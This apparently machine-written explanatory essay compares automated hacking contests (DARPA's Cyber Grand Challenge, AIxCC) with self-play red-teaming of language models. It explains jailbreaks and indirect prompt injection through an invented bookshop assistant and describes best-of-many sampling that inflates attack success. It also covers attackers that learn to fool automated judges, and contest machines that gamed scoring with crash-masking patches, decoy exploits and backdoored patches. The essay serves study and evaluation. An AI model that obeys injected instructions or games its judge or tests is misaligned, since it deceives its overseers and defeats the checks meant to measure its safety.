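# Lessons from automated cyber attack-defense contests for autonomous AI red-teaming

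## Background: automated hacking, automated repair and red-teaming by machine

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In computer security, skilled people long did this by hand, and programs now do much of it. In August 2016, seven such programs competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA (2016) billed as the first all-machine hacking tournament. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC, 2023–2025), admitted systems built on language models. The entrants in both contests were cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find software vulnerabilities, prove they exist and repair them without human help.

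Developers of language models now use a similar method, letting one model attack another and training both on the outcome. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has used it to harden its production models. The security contests are older and left a detailed public record of what the machines missed and which repairs failed. That record is useful to someone training a language model only if the contests resemble this kind of training in the relevant respects.

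### One flaw, from bug to patch

OpenSSL is a free library that many servers use to encrypt their connections. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a feature called heartbeat, in which one side of a connection checks that the other is still there by sending a short message and stating its length. The other side then sends the same message back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one, so a sender who overstated it also got back up to about 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the other computer's memory, which could include login details and cryptographic keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the bug was disclosed in April 2014.

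The missing comparison is the bug, and it counts as a vulnerability because an outsider can exploit it. A proof of vulnerability is an input shown to trigger the flaw, in this case a heartbeat message with a false length. The patch added a short check that discards any such message. For people who could not upgrade immediately, the OpenSSL (2014) advisory suggested rebuilding the library without heartbeats as a stopgap, which also removes the vulnerability but disables the feature. A proper patch removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's functions. If a patch breaks something that worked before, the new fault is called a regression.

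A machine can find such a bug by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable errors. Purely random inputs rarely get far, since most programs reject malformed input early. Many fuzzers therefore use coverage, the share of the code that testing has exercised, to guide their choice of inputs. *Afl Fuzz Approach*, part of the documentation for the widely used fuzzer AFL++, describes the process. The fuzzer takes a sample input from a queue, trims it, and makes many altered copies. If a copy sends the program down a path that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue to be altered later. The inputs gradually reach deeper into the program, without anyone having to specify the input format.

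A test that reaches the faulty line may still not reveal the fault, because most reads beyond the end of a piece of memory do not crash the program. The Fuzzing Project's *Tutorial* gives a minimal example, in which a program stores two numbers, reads a third that does not exist, and carries on with whatever value was in that memory. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program to detect forbidden memory accesses and report the line where they occur. These checks slow the program down. *AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 paper on the best-known sanitizer, gave an average slowdown of 73%, and LLVM's current documentation, also titled *AddressSanitizer*, gives a factor of two, which is still fast enough for millions of test runs.

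Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, ran the fuzzer and the sanitizer together on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. After about six hours, the sanitizer reported an illegal read of about 32 kilobytes in the heartbeat code. Böck tried not to use any knowledge of the bug but knew there was one to find, and conceded that the fuzzer was probably not yet fit for the job in early 2014. Still, the experiment separates two easily confused tasks, triggering a bug and detecting it. The fuzzer produced the bad message, but without the sanitizer that run would most likely have looked like all the others.

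### Two kinds of contest

In an attack-defense contest, every team receives a copy of the same machine, which runs several services that contain vulnerabilities. Each team keeps its own copy running and repairs it while attacking the other teams' copies. The attackers try to capture flags, which are secret strings stored inside the services. According to *Playing a CTF*, the ENOWARS guide for players, the organizers' server deposits the flags through each service's ordinary functions and later retrieves them the same way. Rival teams have no legitimate access to the flags, so they need an exploit, which is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

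A team could protect itself from every attack by switching off its machine, so many contests also score availability. For example, the CTF Gameserver, software written for a yearly contest called FAUST CTF, includes a checker that tests whether the services on every team's machine still work. But Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, a set of rules for the contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, gave 40% of the score to attack, 40% to defense and 20% to separate puzzles, with nothing for uptime.

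In a find-and-fix contest such as AIxCC, the organizers hand out software and entrants submit proofs of vulnerability and patches for scoring, without facing opposing machines. *SoK*, an analysis of AIxCC (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), reports that a patch earned three times as many points as a proof because it saves developers more work. Brumley (2018) recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that competitors in that challenge, an attack-defense contest, received one another's patches and could look for ways around them. A patch in an attack-defense contest therefore has to survive opponents who have studied it, rather than a fixed set of tests as in a find-and-fix contest, and this difference bears on the comparison with language models.

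### Attacks on language models

A made-up example will introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant on its website, and the assistant's developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a crime novel.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it is trained to refuse. A customer uses one when they get the assistant to reveal an ending, for example by wrapping the question in a role-play. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it disobey the developer or user it works for. Wallace and colleagues call the injection direct when the text comes from the person chatting with the model. An indirect injection is in material the model reads while working. For example, somebody might hide an instruction to reveal the ending in a customer review, and the assistant might obey it when a shopper asks only for a summary of the reviews.

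The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate is hard to interpret without its counting rule, because counting by attack and counting by task can give very different numbers. If a tester tries to extract a hundred endings and gets twenty on the first attempt, the rate is 20%. If the tester may ask fifty times for each ending and needs to succeed only once, the rate for the same assistant may be much higher. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had reached 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one, while its rival got a single answer.

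The developer can respond with adversarial training, which means collecting or generating attacks and rewarding the model for resisting them. The obvious risk is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. An assistant that won't say who wrote a novel or what happens in chapter one gives away no endings, but it is useless to the shop. Another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues note, is that collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model quickly overfits to the patterns it has seen and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

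Self-play is meant to supply attacks that keep changing. The attacker and defender, which can be one model or several, learn by playing against each other. In the bookshop example, the attacker would earn a reward for each ending it extracts, and the assistant would earn one for not revealing it. In GPT-Red's training, the defender also had to complete its task, so it could not earn a reward by refusing everything. A judge, either a program or another model, decides whether an attack or a defense succeeded.

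### The comparison, and three reasons to doubt it

Put side by side, the two fields seem to have the same parts:

| Software security | Language-model safety | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Adversarial prompt (jailbreak or prompt injection) | An input that makes the system do what its owner has ruled out |
| Patch | Training update | A change meant to stop the attack |
| Service availability | Helpfulness | The legitimate work that a defense must leave intact |
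| Crash detector | Judge | The means of deciding whether an attack worked |

Availability and helpfulness probably match best. A team that unplugs its server and an assistant that refuses every question both prevent attacks from succeeding, but neither does anything useful, so the remedy in both fields is to score ordinary work along with security. The other pairs match less well because a crash is easier to verify than a harmful answer, a patch is local while a training update can alter any behavior, and a model's answers vary between runs.

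A sanitizer applies a fixed rule about memory. It can raise false alarms in programs that manage memory in unusual ways, as AddressSanitizer's own reports warn, but anybody can run the input again and check. No such rule exists for harm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that nobody can write an exhaustive list of the phrases or criteria that make an answer a successful jailbreak, so the judge has to interpret meaning. Even in the bookshop example, the judge has to decide whether saying that the butler "has his reasons" is a spoiler.

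Studies disagree about how well automated judges perform. *GuidedBench* (2025) drew 700 answers at random from a larger set and had two experts label them. The experts agreed with each other on 93.4%, and three language-model judges agreed with one expert or the other on between 88.5% and 97.1%, which suggests that a machine does about as well as a person. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four common judges on 6,642 human-labeled answers from four models under several kinds of attack, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Much of the gap may come from how the answers were chosen. The labelers in the second study saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges were also open models published in 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

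But attackers look for the cases that are hard to judge. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 tries per request and keeps the answer the judge scores highest, so the judge's mistakes accumulate. In self-play, the judge's verdict is also the attacker's reward, so the attacker may learn to produce answers that only look harmful to the judge. Judges also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave 596 human-labeled answers to three language-model judges, and the share of harmful answers they caught ranged from 6% to 65%, depending on the judge.

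Nor does it help to use one judge throughout, since its errors can differ from system to system. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more on one system and raises more false alarms on the other.

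The second doubt is about the repair. The Heartbleed patch added one check, and a programmer can read it and see which messages it discards. A training update changes a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every answer. Training the bookshop's assistant harder on endings might make it evasive about plots in general, or about how the First World War ended, or might do neither. The developer could not tell which by reading the changed weights and would have to test the assistant, but no test covers everything a customer might ask.

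Even a local patch can affect the rest of a program, since other code may rely on the behavior it changes. This is why contests retest a program's functions after a repair. The broad effects of a training update can also be an advantage. The heartbeat check stops one bug, whereas a model that has learned to ignore instructions hidden in reviews may also ignore those hidden in emails, even though nobody had thought to try that attack.

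Finally, the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its verdict varied between runs for 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of this variation is noise from the judge. Programs can behave randomly too, and encrypted connections depend on randomness, but Böck switched off OpenSSL's random numbers for testing. Setting a model's temperature to zero should also remove the randomness, but the verdict still changed for 5–12% of Larsen's requests at that setting.

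Because a model's answers vary randomly, an attack succeeds only with some probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and the 392 attempts in the jailbreak comparison, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect without using a jailbreak. They gave an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of them actually innocuous, 50 times each at high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%. Unlike the check in OpenSSL, which rejects an overlong heartbeat on every attempt, a training update may only reduce an attack's chance of success. A reduction from 5% to 1% helps against someone who tries once but makes almost no difference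 against a program that can try 400 times.

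## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: seven machines attack and defend

The Cyber Grand Challenge had two stages with different rules. In the qualifier, in June 2015, each system worked alone for 24 hours on the same 131 programs. The seven highest-scoring systems attacked one another for almost ten hours in the final, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Between the two stages, the organizers changed how they scored security, which made it possible to do well in the final by doing nothing, and the winning machine did nothing for much of the second half.

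All the programs were new. Each author planted at least one flaw and supplied an exploit to prove that it was real, so the organizers had an answer key. Nobody has one for ordinary software. The price was realism. The programs ran on a miniature operating system, DECREE, which offered them seven basic operations and no file storage. Many members of Team Shellphish, who describe their entry in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible. (AIxCC used real C and Java projects, as Zhang and colleagues note.)

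The final also had a stricter standard for a proof of vulnerability. In the qualifier, any input that crashed a program was enough. In the final, the input had to either crash the program in a controlled way, which represented taking it over, or extract four bytes of secret data, which represented theft.

The final ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. (Many accounts give 95 because the first was round 0.) During the final, 82 network services were added and removed, usually with fifteen active at a time. A machine could replace any of its services with a patched version, but the service then went offline for one round, during which rivals could examine the patch.

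### The scoring, and what changed

Both stages used the same formula for each program:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Price, Zhivich and colleagues multiplied the terms of the score so that nobody could win by excelling at just one, as they describe in *House Rules* (2018).

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores. One depended on how many of the author's tests the patched program still passed, and the other fell as the program used more time or memory than the original. The organizers did not penalize overheads of up to 10% in the qualifier and 5% in the final. In the qualifier, an overhead of 100% reduced the second score to zero.

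The Evaluation score rewarded successful attacks. It started at 1 and, in the qualifier, rose to 2 for a working proof of vulnerability. In the final, it rose by one sixth for each rival the machine exploited in that round.

Security is the term that changed most. In the qualifier, a patch that stopped none of the author's exploits scored 0. Otherwise it scored

security = 1 + ½ (R + C),

where R, from 0 to 1, measures how well the patch held up against the author's exploits, and C is 1 if it stopped every exploit that rival machines had submitted and 0 if it did not. In the final, security was 2 if no rival exploited the service that round and 1 if at least one did.

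The qualifier needed exploits from both the challenge author and rival teams. The author's exploits gave every entrant the same test, but there can be several ways to exploit one flaw, and a patch may block the author's way while leaving another open. Rivals' exploits tested for that. Using only rivals' exploits would have invited cheating, because the qualifier was online and open to many teams. A team could have registered sham entrants and had them submit exploits that its real entry could already block.

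For the final, the designers expected the machines to keep changing their services in response to attacks. An exploit written for the original program would probably stop working after the first round, so the designers dropped the program authors' exploits. As a result, only exploits found by the seven machines tested a service's security.

Price and colleagues calculated how much four simple strategies would score per program with flawless patches and exploits. For the final, they assumed a single opponent that does nothing.

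| Strategy | Qualifier | Final | Idle opponent's score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (patch and attack) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defense only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offense only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the qualifier, a machine that did not patch scored nothing. In the final, patching makes no difference against an idle opponent. A machine that attacks and patches scores the same as one that only attacks, and a machine that only patches scores the same as one that does nothing.

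### When a patch pays

How long does an attack have to last before a patch is worth a round offline? Take one service, and leave out evaluation, which multiplies both options by the same factor if the machine's own attacks go equally well either way. Suppose rivals have begun to exploit the service and would keep doing so for n rounds. If the machine leaves the service alone, it earns 1 per round, or n in total. If it installs a perfect patch, it earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the others, or 2(n − 1). The patch is better when

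2(n − 1) > n, that is, when n > 2.

For an attack of exactly two rounds the options tie. For a one-round attack, patching throws away a point.

Now suppose the patch slows the service enough to reduce availability to 0.9. A patched round then earns 1.8, and the condition becomes 1.8(n − 1) > n, or n > 2.25. Since rounds are whole, the attack still has to last three of them. But the slowdown also continues after the attack would have ended. If the service has T rounds left in play, the unpatched version earns 2T − n over that time and the patched one 1.8(T − 1), so the patch pays only if

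n > 0.2T + 1.8.

The organizers kept every service in play for at least ten rounds. A patch is justified only if the attack lasts at least four rounds when ten remain, or six when seventeen remain. Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built the winning machine, Mayhem, also says from experience that if overhead exceeds 5%, it could be better to keep running the original buggy program.

Knowing n was the hard part. The game reported when one of a machine's services had crashed but not whether a rival had exploited it, and nobody could know whether an attack would start next round. Mayhem's team captain, Alex Rebert, told Vamosi in the podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that his team used a rule of thumb. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, they assumed that rivals would find it too, and patched. Shellphish considered patching only in response to exploitation but judged exploitation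 too difficult to detect, so it had its machine, Mechanical Phish, patch everything once.

That decision rested on Shellphish's assumption that about 70% of the services would be exploited in the final, similar to the share of programs that entrants had crashed in the qualifier. Rivals proved 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, or 24%. The stricter definition of a proof probably explains part of the gap, since Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 into exploits.

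### An idle machine in third place

A blogger writing as fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to calculate what a machine that did nothing would have scored. For each round, the calculation gives the machine 200 points per service (the official scale multiplies the formula by 100), or 100 if any team had exploited that service on any rival. Its total of 258,500 would have placed it third, behind Mayhem (270,042) and Xandra (262,036) but ahead of Mechanical Phish, and won it the $750,000 prize.

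fuzyll attaches two caveats. The calculation trusts the organizers' round scores, which fuzyll had not fully audited. And some exploits may have reached the game only after every rival had patched. Those would have failed everywhere and left no trace among the successes, yet they would have worked on a machine that never patched, so the true idle score could be lower.

The idle machine's estimated score should also be lowered a little, because fuzyll credits it with perfect availability and measurements were noisy. In the first round of each service, before anyone could have patched it, average availability ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for the unluckiest, Shellphish. At 0.9824, the idle machine would still have had a respectable score of about 253,950, but it would have come fourth instead of third.

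Shellphish ran its own version under the harsher assumption that once anyone had exploited a service, the idle machine would lose points on it for as long as the service stayed in play. The idle machine, which Shellphish called "Team NOP", still came third with 255,678 points. Shellphish then recalculated the score of its own machine, Mechanical Phish, under two other policies. If it had attacked as it really did but never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service only after launching its own exploit against that service, on the theory that victims would copy the exploit and send it back, it would have scored 271,506 and won.

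Judging by fuzyll's table, patching every service could have scored better than doing nothing. Counting each service once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 service-rounds, and the idle score implies attacks in 259 of them. Each service was therefore attacked in an average of 3.2 rounds, more than the two needed to offset the points lost by deploying a perfect patch. A machine that patched all 82 services before any attack began, with patches that stopped every attack and slowed nothing, would have scored 268,000 without attacking anyone. At 90% availability, the same policy would have scored 241,200. Below about 96.5%, it would have scored less than a machine that did nothing, so the policy needed almost perfect patches, which no machine had.

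Shellphish tested its patches on programs from the qualifier, found that fewer than 2% broke a program or slowed it badly, and dropped further performance and functionality testing. But the qualifier programs were a poor guide to the new ones. In the final, its machine, Mechanical Phish, had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing bug also made the machine submit several different patches for some services, and each new submission took the service offline for another round. Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone, more than the gap between it and the winner.

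*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to model the timing of attacks and patches. Brumley and Shellphish's founder, Giovanni Vigna, were among its co-authors. In the model, a player who knows of a flaw can attack with it, patch it or keep it for later. The victim of an attack may capture the exploit and reuse it, and a rival may work out the flaw from a patch. Earlier models had concluded that at least one side should always attack. Bao and colleagues found cases in which both sides do best to patch and never attack, provided that captured exploits are likely to be reused against the attacker and both sides patch quickly.

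They then replayed the final with a "Strategic-Shellphish", estimating each side's abilities from the first 15 rounds. It first assumed that patches would not reduce availability, measured the actual loss once a patch was running, and withdrew some patches when that loss outweighed the expected damage from attacks. It scored 268,543, enough for second place.

| Machine or policy | Points |
|---|---|
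| *Mechanical Phish, patching after attacking* (Team Shellphish) | 271,506 |
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| *Strategic-Shellphish* (Bao and colleagues) | 268,543 |
| *Mechanical Phish, never patching* (Team Shellphish) | 267,065 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Idle machine* (fuzyll) | 258,500 |
| *Idle machine, harsher assumption* (Team Shellphish) | 255,678 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
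| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

The rows in italics are recalculations that hold the rivals' behavior fixed, but in a real rerun the rivals would react. In the extreme case, if all seven machines had idled with perfect availability, each would have scored 284,400, more than the actual winner. But any one of them could then have pulled ahead by attacking, because the others' services were full of flaws that nobody was repairing. Idling was a good response to what the six opponents did in 2016, but it would be a poor plan against opponents that could exploit most of the services.

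A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, also titled *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, defends the organizers by arguing that the result was hard to foresee. That is partly right, since the rules showed that an untouched, unattacked service earned 2, but nobody knew in advance how few services the machines would exploit. fuzyll also thinks the design was solid and blames the immaturity of the machines, but notes that the final, unlike the qualifier, had no "oracle", a known set of flaws on which to score everyone. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the authors' exploits might have given teams more reason to deploy defenses.

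### How Mayhem won while switched off, in effect

Mayhem's failure during the contest itself accidentally tested the value of idleness. Its builders were watching the data that DARPA passed out of the sealed arena and noticed that the machine had stopped sending anything. They had programmed it always to send something, even fake attacks, so they knew it had failed. They asked for a reboot, but DARPA refused because the contest was supposed to be fully autonomous.

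Mayhem's builders never established the cause. Their best guess was that Mayhem was receiving data faster than it could process it, fell further behind, and ended up submitting work for rounds that were already over. They had never run it for that long. DARPA's rehearsals could not have exposed the fault either, since Shellphish recalls that they generally lasted about half an hour. The builders' account rules out TechBeacon's speculation that Mayhem had gone quiet because it judged the risks of patching too high.

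fuzyll's round-by-round scores show why the failure did so little harm. By the end of round 39, Mayhem was 11,927 points ahead of the imaginary idle machine. At the end of the game it was 11,542 ahead. It had earned practically the whole of its advantage between rounds 7 and 29, and for the rest of the day it scored about what an idle machine would.

The timing of Mayhem's crash was lucky. In rounds 17 to 22, rivals were exploiting six of the fifteen services in play, so there was a lot to gain from good attacks and good patches. In most rounds between 30 and 56, they were exploiting only one. Rebert also suspected that Mayhem benefited when it stopped attacking, because rivals could no longer copy its exploits. Shellphish dates Mayhem's last captured flag in the first half of the game to round 49, by which time Mayhem had exploited ten services. If it had crashed at round 10 instead, it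 would have led an idle machine by less than 2,000 points and would probably have finished behind Xandra.

The teams that attacked and defended best did not always rank highest. Mechanical Phish captured 402 flags to Mayhem's 187, exploited the most services and lost flags on the fewest (12), but came third. Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues, who built Xandra, report that it ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation. Fewer attacks in total succeeded against Xandra's patches than against Mechanical Phish's, and Shellphish guesses that Xandra patched only when it detected an exploit.

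### Damage from the machines' own patches

Rubeus, entered by the team Deep Red, lost many points through patching. In rounds 26 to 29 it scored 1,687, 744, 1,002 and 1,353 points, while an idle machine would have earned 2,700 or 2,800 in each round. Its total for those four rounds was about 6,300 points lower than an idle machine's would have been, and it missed third place by 2,693. TechBeacon attributes the loss to a patch that hurt the performance of the system it was meant to secure.

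A single bad patch could have such broad effects because a team's services shared one computer. Price and colleagues found that at least two teams had badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements. In round 39, Shellphish patched one service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed over the next two rounds. Mechanical Phish treated the readings as correct and withdrew every running patch, which led to three poor rounds and left the services exposed again. Shellphish says Deep Red told it of similar interference. The patch that hurt Rubeus may therefore have done no harm to the service it repaired but severe harm to the others, and a test of that one service would have missed the problem.

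The security company Trail of Bits did not reach the final, which had seven places. Its account, *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), describes a system that found vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 qualifying programs, the second-best result, and patched 94. Of the patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 did not work. The company's own measurements put the system in second place with 106 points, but its official score was 21.36, which placed it ninth.

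The team's error was to reduce its patches' memory use when it should have reduced their processor time. Its own tests suggested that the patches used too much memory and little extra processor time, so it rewrote them to save memory at the expense of processor time. For its slowest patching method, it had measured a median overhead of 33% in processor time and 69% in memory, but the official figures for the qualifier were 76% and 28%.

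DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tailor a system to them. Its guide *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* showed entrants how to approximate the measurements and warned that the real ones were more precise. Entrants could try the official system at two practice events, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second, for which the company accepts the blame. Price and colleagues now think the secrecy created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the measurements wrongly. Secrecy stopped entrants from optimizing for the exact metric, but they could still optimize for an inaccurate estimate of it.

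### Playing the score

Other entrants understood the scoring and exploited it. In the qualifier, a program counted as vulnerable if it crashed. Shellphish later examined its competitors' patches and found that at least one qualifying team had made programs exit wherever they would have crashed. Because an exit didn't count as a crash, the patch earned defense points even though an attacker could still shut the program down at will. Shellphish's own method was gentler but similar. It checked for an illegal memory access and exited if it found one.

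The fixed set of tests allowed another shortcut. The organizers ran exploits written for the original program, and no attacker could adapt them, so a patch could defeat every exploit in the test by rearranging the program's memory without repairing the flaw. This is pure overfitting to known attacks, and Shellphish calls such tricks extremely effective in the qualifier.

The organizers wanted patches that corrected specific flaws, so they penalized patches for using extra time and memory. They hoped this would discourage general hardening, which adds checks throughout a program to make many kinds of flaw harder to exploit. But the programs were so small that even a sensible patch could increase their resource use by a large proportion, so the organizers padded them with unnecessary data and computation. Teams could strip out the padding and use the time and memory they saved for general hardening.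 Shellphish also sped up the programs' unoptimized code, and reports that its patches often caused no overall loss of performance. Many replacement services in the final used fewer resources than the originals. Price and colleagues conclude that on small programs a performance penalty cannot by itself force teams to write targeted repairs.

Failed exploits carried no penalty, so several teams sent useless ones to hide the real ones and waste rivals' time. Mayhem sent inputs that crashed a service without exploiting it, to provoke rivals into patching and so losing a round. Another machine sent random guesses at the secret data whenever it had no working exploit. One guess was right, but at least twice the machine also replaced working exploits with guesses and stopped scoring.

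Another team wrote exploits that, after scoring, kept the victim's processor busy and slowed the other services on the same computer. The organizers had limited how many exploits a team could send, to prevent teams from flooding rivals with traffic, but they had not foreseen this attack. Price and colleagues did not check whether it measurably lowered anyone's score, but the harm teams did to themselves with slow patches suggests it could have.

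The strangest maneuvers involved patches. Rebert believed that letting rivals see each other's patches made teams more careful. But several teams turned the access into a weapon:

- One added a fake vulnerability to most of its patches. It was easy to find and impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted exploits on it.
- Shellphish added code that made analysis tools hang or mislead their users.
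- Multiple teams hid back doors in their patches, to punish any rival that copied them. No rival did.

Shellphish concluded that other teams' patches were also too dangerous to study closely. It ran only a quick analysis on them, enough to adjust its exploits to simple changes, and knew of no team that did more. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by mistake. Patches in the final mostly faced exploits developed against the original programs, much as in the qualifier, even though opponents could study the patches. The lack of exploited patch flaws is therefore weak evidence of how many patches were faulty.

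The designers had looked for ways to exploit their own scoring beforehand by imagining teams that only defended, only attacked or did nothing, and they changed the rules several times as a result. AIxCC's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview v1.0* (2023) cites their account.

### How far one tournament can be trusted

Mike Walker, who ran the contest, said in DARPA's announcement *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that it had given "clear proof of principle" for automated defense at machine speed. One event is enough to support that claim. Before 2016 it was an open question whether programs could find, exploit and patch flaws for a whole day without help, and seven machines did so, though with interruptions. The contest also showed that even a carefully designed scoring system can reward a machine for doing nothing.

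The ranking alone is not enough to compare the machines, because luck also affected their scores. The organizers worked hard to make measurements repeatable, even drawing all the game's randomness from a generator with a known starting value. Even so, the luckiest and unluckiest teams differed by 1.6 percentage points in availability before either had done anything. Swapping their luck would shift their relative scores by about 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place or third and fourth. Shellphish, which had the most to gain from this argument, accepts that Mayhem would have won regardless.

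The contest's rates also don't carry over to ordinary software. The machines proved flaws in 24% of the services, but these services were much smaller than most real network programs, ran on a toy operating system and each had at least one flaw to find. We can't infer from this what share of a web browser's flaws the same machines would have found. The answer key may also be incomplete, because it lists only the flaws that authors planted. TechBeacon reports that Xandra found one the designers didn't know about.

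The day after its victory, Mayhem entered the DEF CON contest against 14 human teams. It came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. But it finished only 1,321 points behind the team above it and had been ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Brumley, who also mentored the winning team, recalls that Mayhem took a fraction of a second to write an exploit for a line of code that his players suspected was vulnerable but couldn't exploit. Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to find.

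## The AI Cyber Challenge and matches between language-model agents

AIxCC's entrants could use language models, which can look for kinds of flaw that nobody programmed them to find. The contest began with 42 teams, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. In the final, the seven systems worked for about 143 hours, and the rules strictly prohibited human interaction (Trail of Bits, 2025). DARPA announced the results on August 8, 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won. Trail of Bits, a company whose entry had missed the 2016 final, came second. Theori, a security company whose team included people who had worked on Mayhem, came third.

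The systems never attacked one another. They affected one another only indirectly, because a patch had to stop every proof of vulnerability that any team or the organizers had produced for the flaw it was meant to fix, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

### Real projects with planted flaws

The 48 scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged from a small image library of 16,000 lines to the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. Each project came with one or more harnesses, small programs that pass an input to part of the project so that a fuzzer can test it. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness could cause a crash. In 16 challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours to find them. In the other 32, called "delta" challenges,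 the systems received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed.

A language model has probably read about famous flaws in public software, along with their fixes, so it could score by remembering. To prevent this, the organizers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones. They gave up some realism to do so. Zhang and colleagues, whose post-contest analysis is the fullest account of the final, mention three back doors that were labeled with the word "flag" and could simply be deleted. (The analysis has members of the winning team and some of the organizers among its authors.)

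Five of the seven systems combined fuzzing with language-model agents that read the code and wrote inputs to trigger a suspected flaw. Theori relied on language models the most. Its system first used language models and a conventional analysis tool to list suspicious places in the code (Theori, 2025). About 99.9% of the conventional tool's reports were false alarms, so a language model scored each report for plausibility, at about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then examined the top fifth, at about 50 cents per report. For the reports that passed this review, another agent worked out the harness's input format and tried inputs until one crashed the program. The system also gave these inputs to the fuzzers as starting points, and sometimes a fuzzer used them to crash the program before the agent did.

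### Points for speed, deductions for inaccuracy

For each challenge, a system scored

A × (proofs + patches + report assessments + bundles),

where A is an accuracy multiplier. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Report assessments were worth up to 1 point each. In these, the organizers sent a warning from a program that analyzes code without running it, and the system had to say whether the flaw was real. A bundle linked the findings that belonged to one flaw. A correct link between a proof and a patch earned half their combined value again, with up to 3 extra points for linking them to one of the organizers' warnings. An incorrect bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have gained.

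The value of proofs, patches and assessments fell with time. The organizers multiplied each by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. A system that immediately submitted a proof, a patch and a correct bundle of the two would earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, and one that did so at the last moment would earn 6.

The accuracy multiplier was

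A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Proofs that did not reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, and so did patches that fixed nothing or merely duplicated a better patch. Duplicate proofs did not count either way, nor did patches that failed only the functionality tests.

Because of the fourth power, the first few errors barely reduce a system's score. Suppose a system has earned 24 points on a challenge with six accurate submissions. One inaccurate submission lowers that score by 0.01 points, six lower it by 1.5 and eighteen by 7.6. A first speculative patch, worth 3 to 6 points if it works, is therefore worth submitting even if it has only a 1 in 200 chance of working, but a system that submits dozens of bad patches on one challenge loses a large part of its score for that challenge.

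| Team | Proofs | Patches | Report assessments | Bundles | Final score | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
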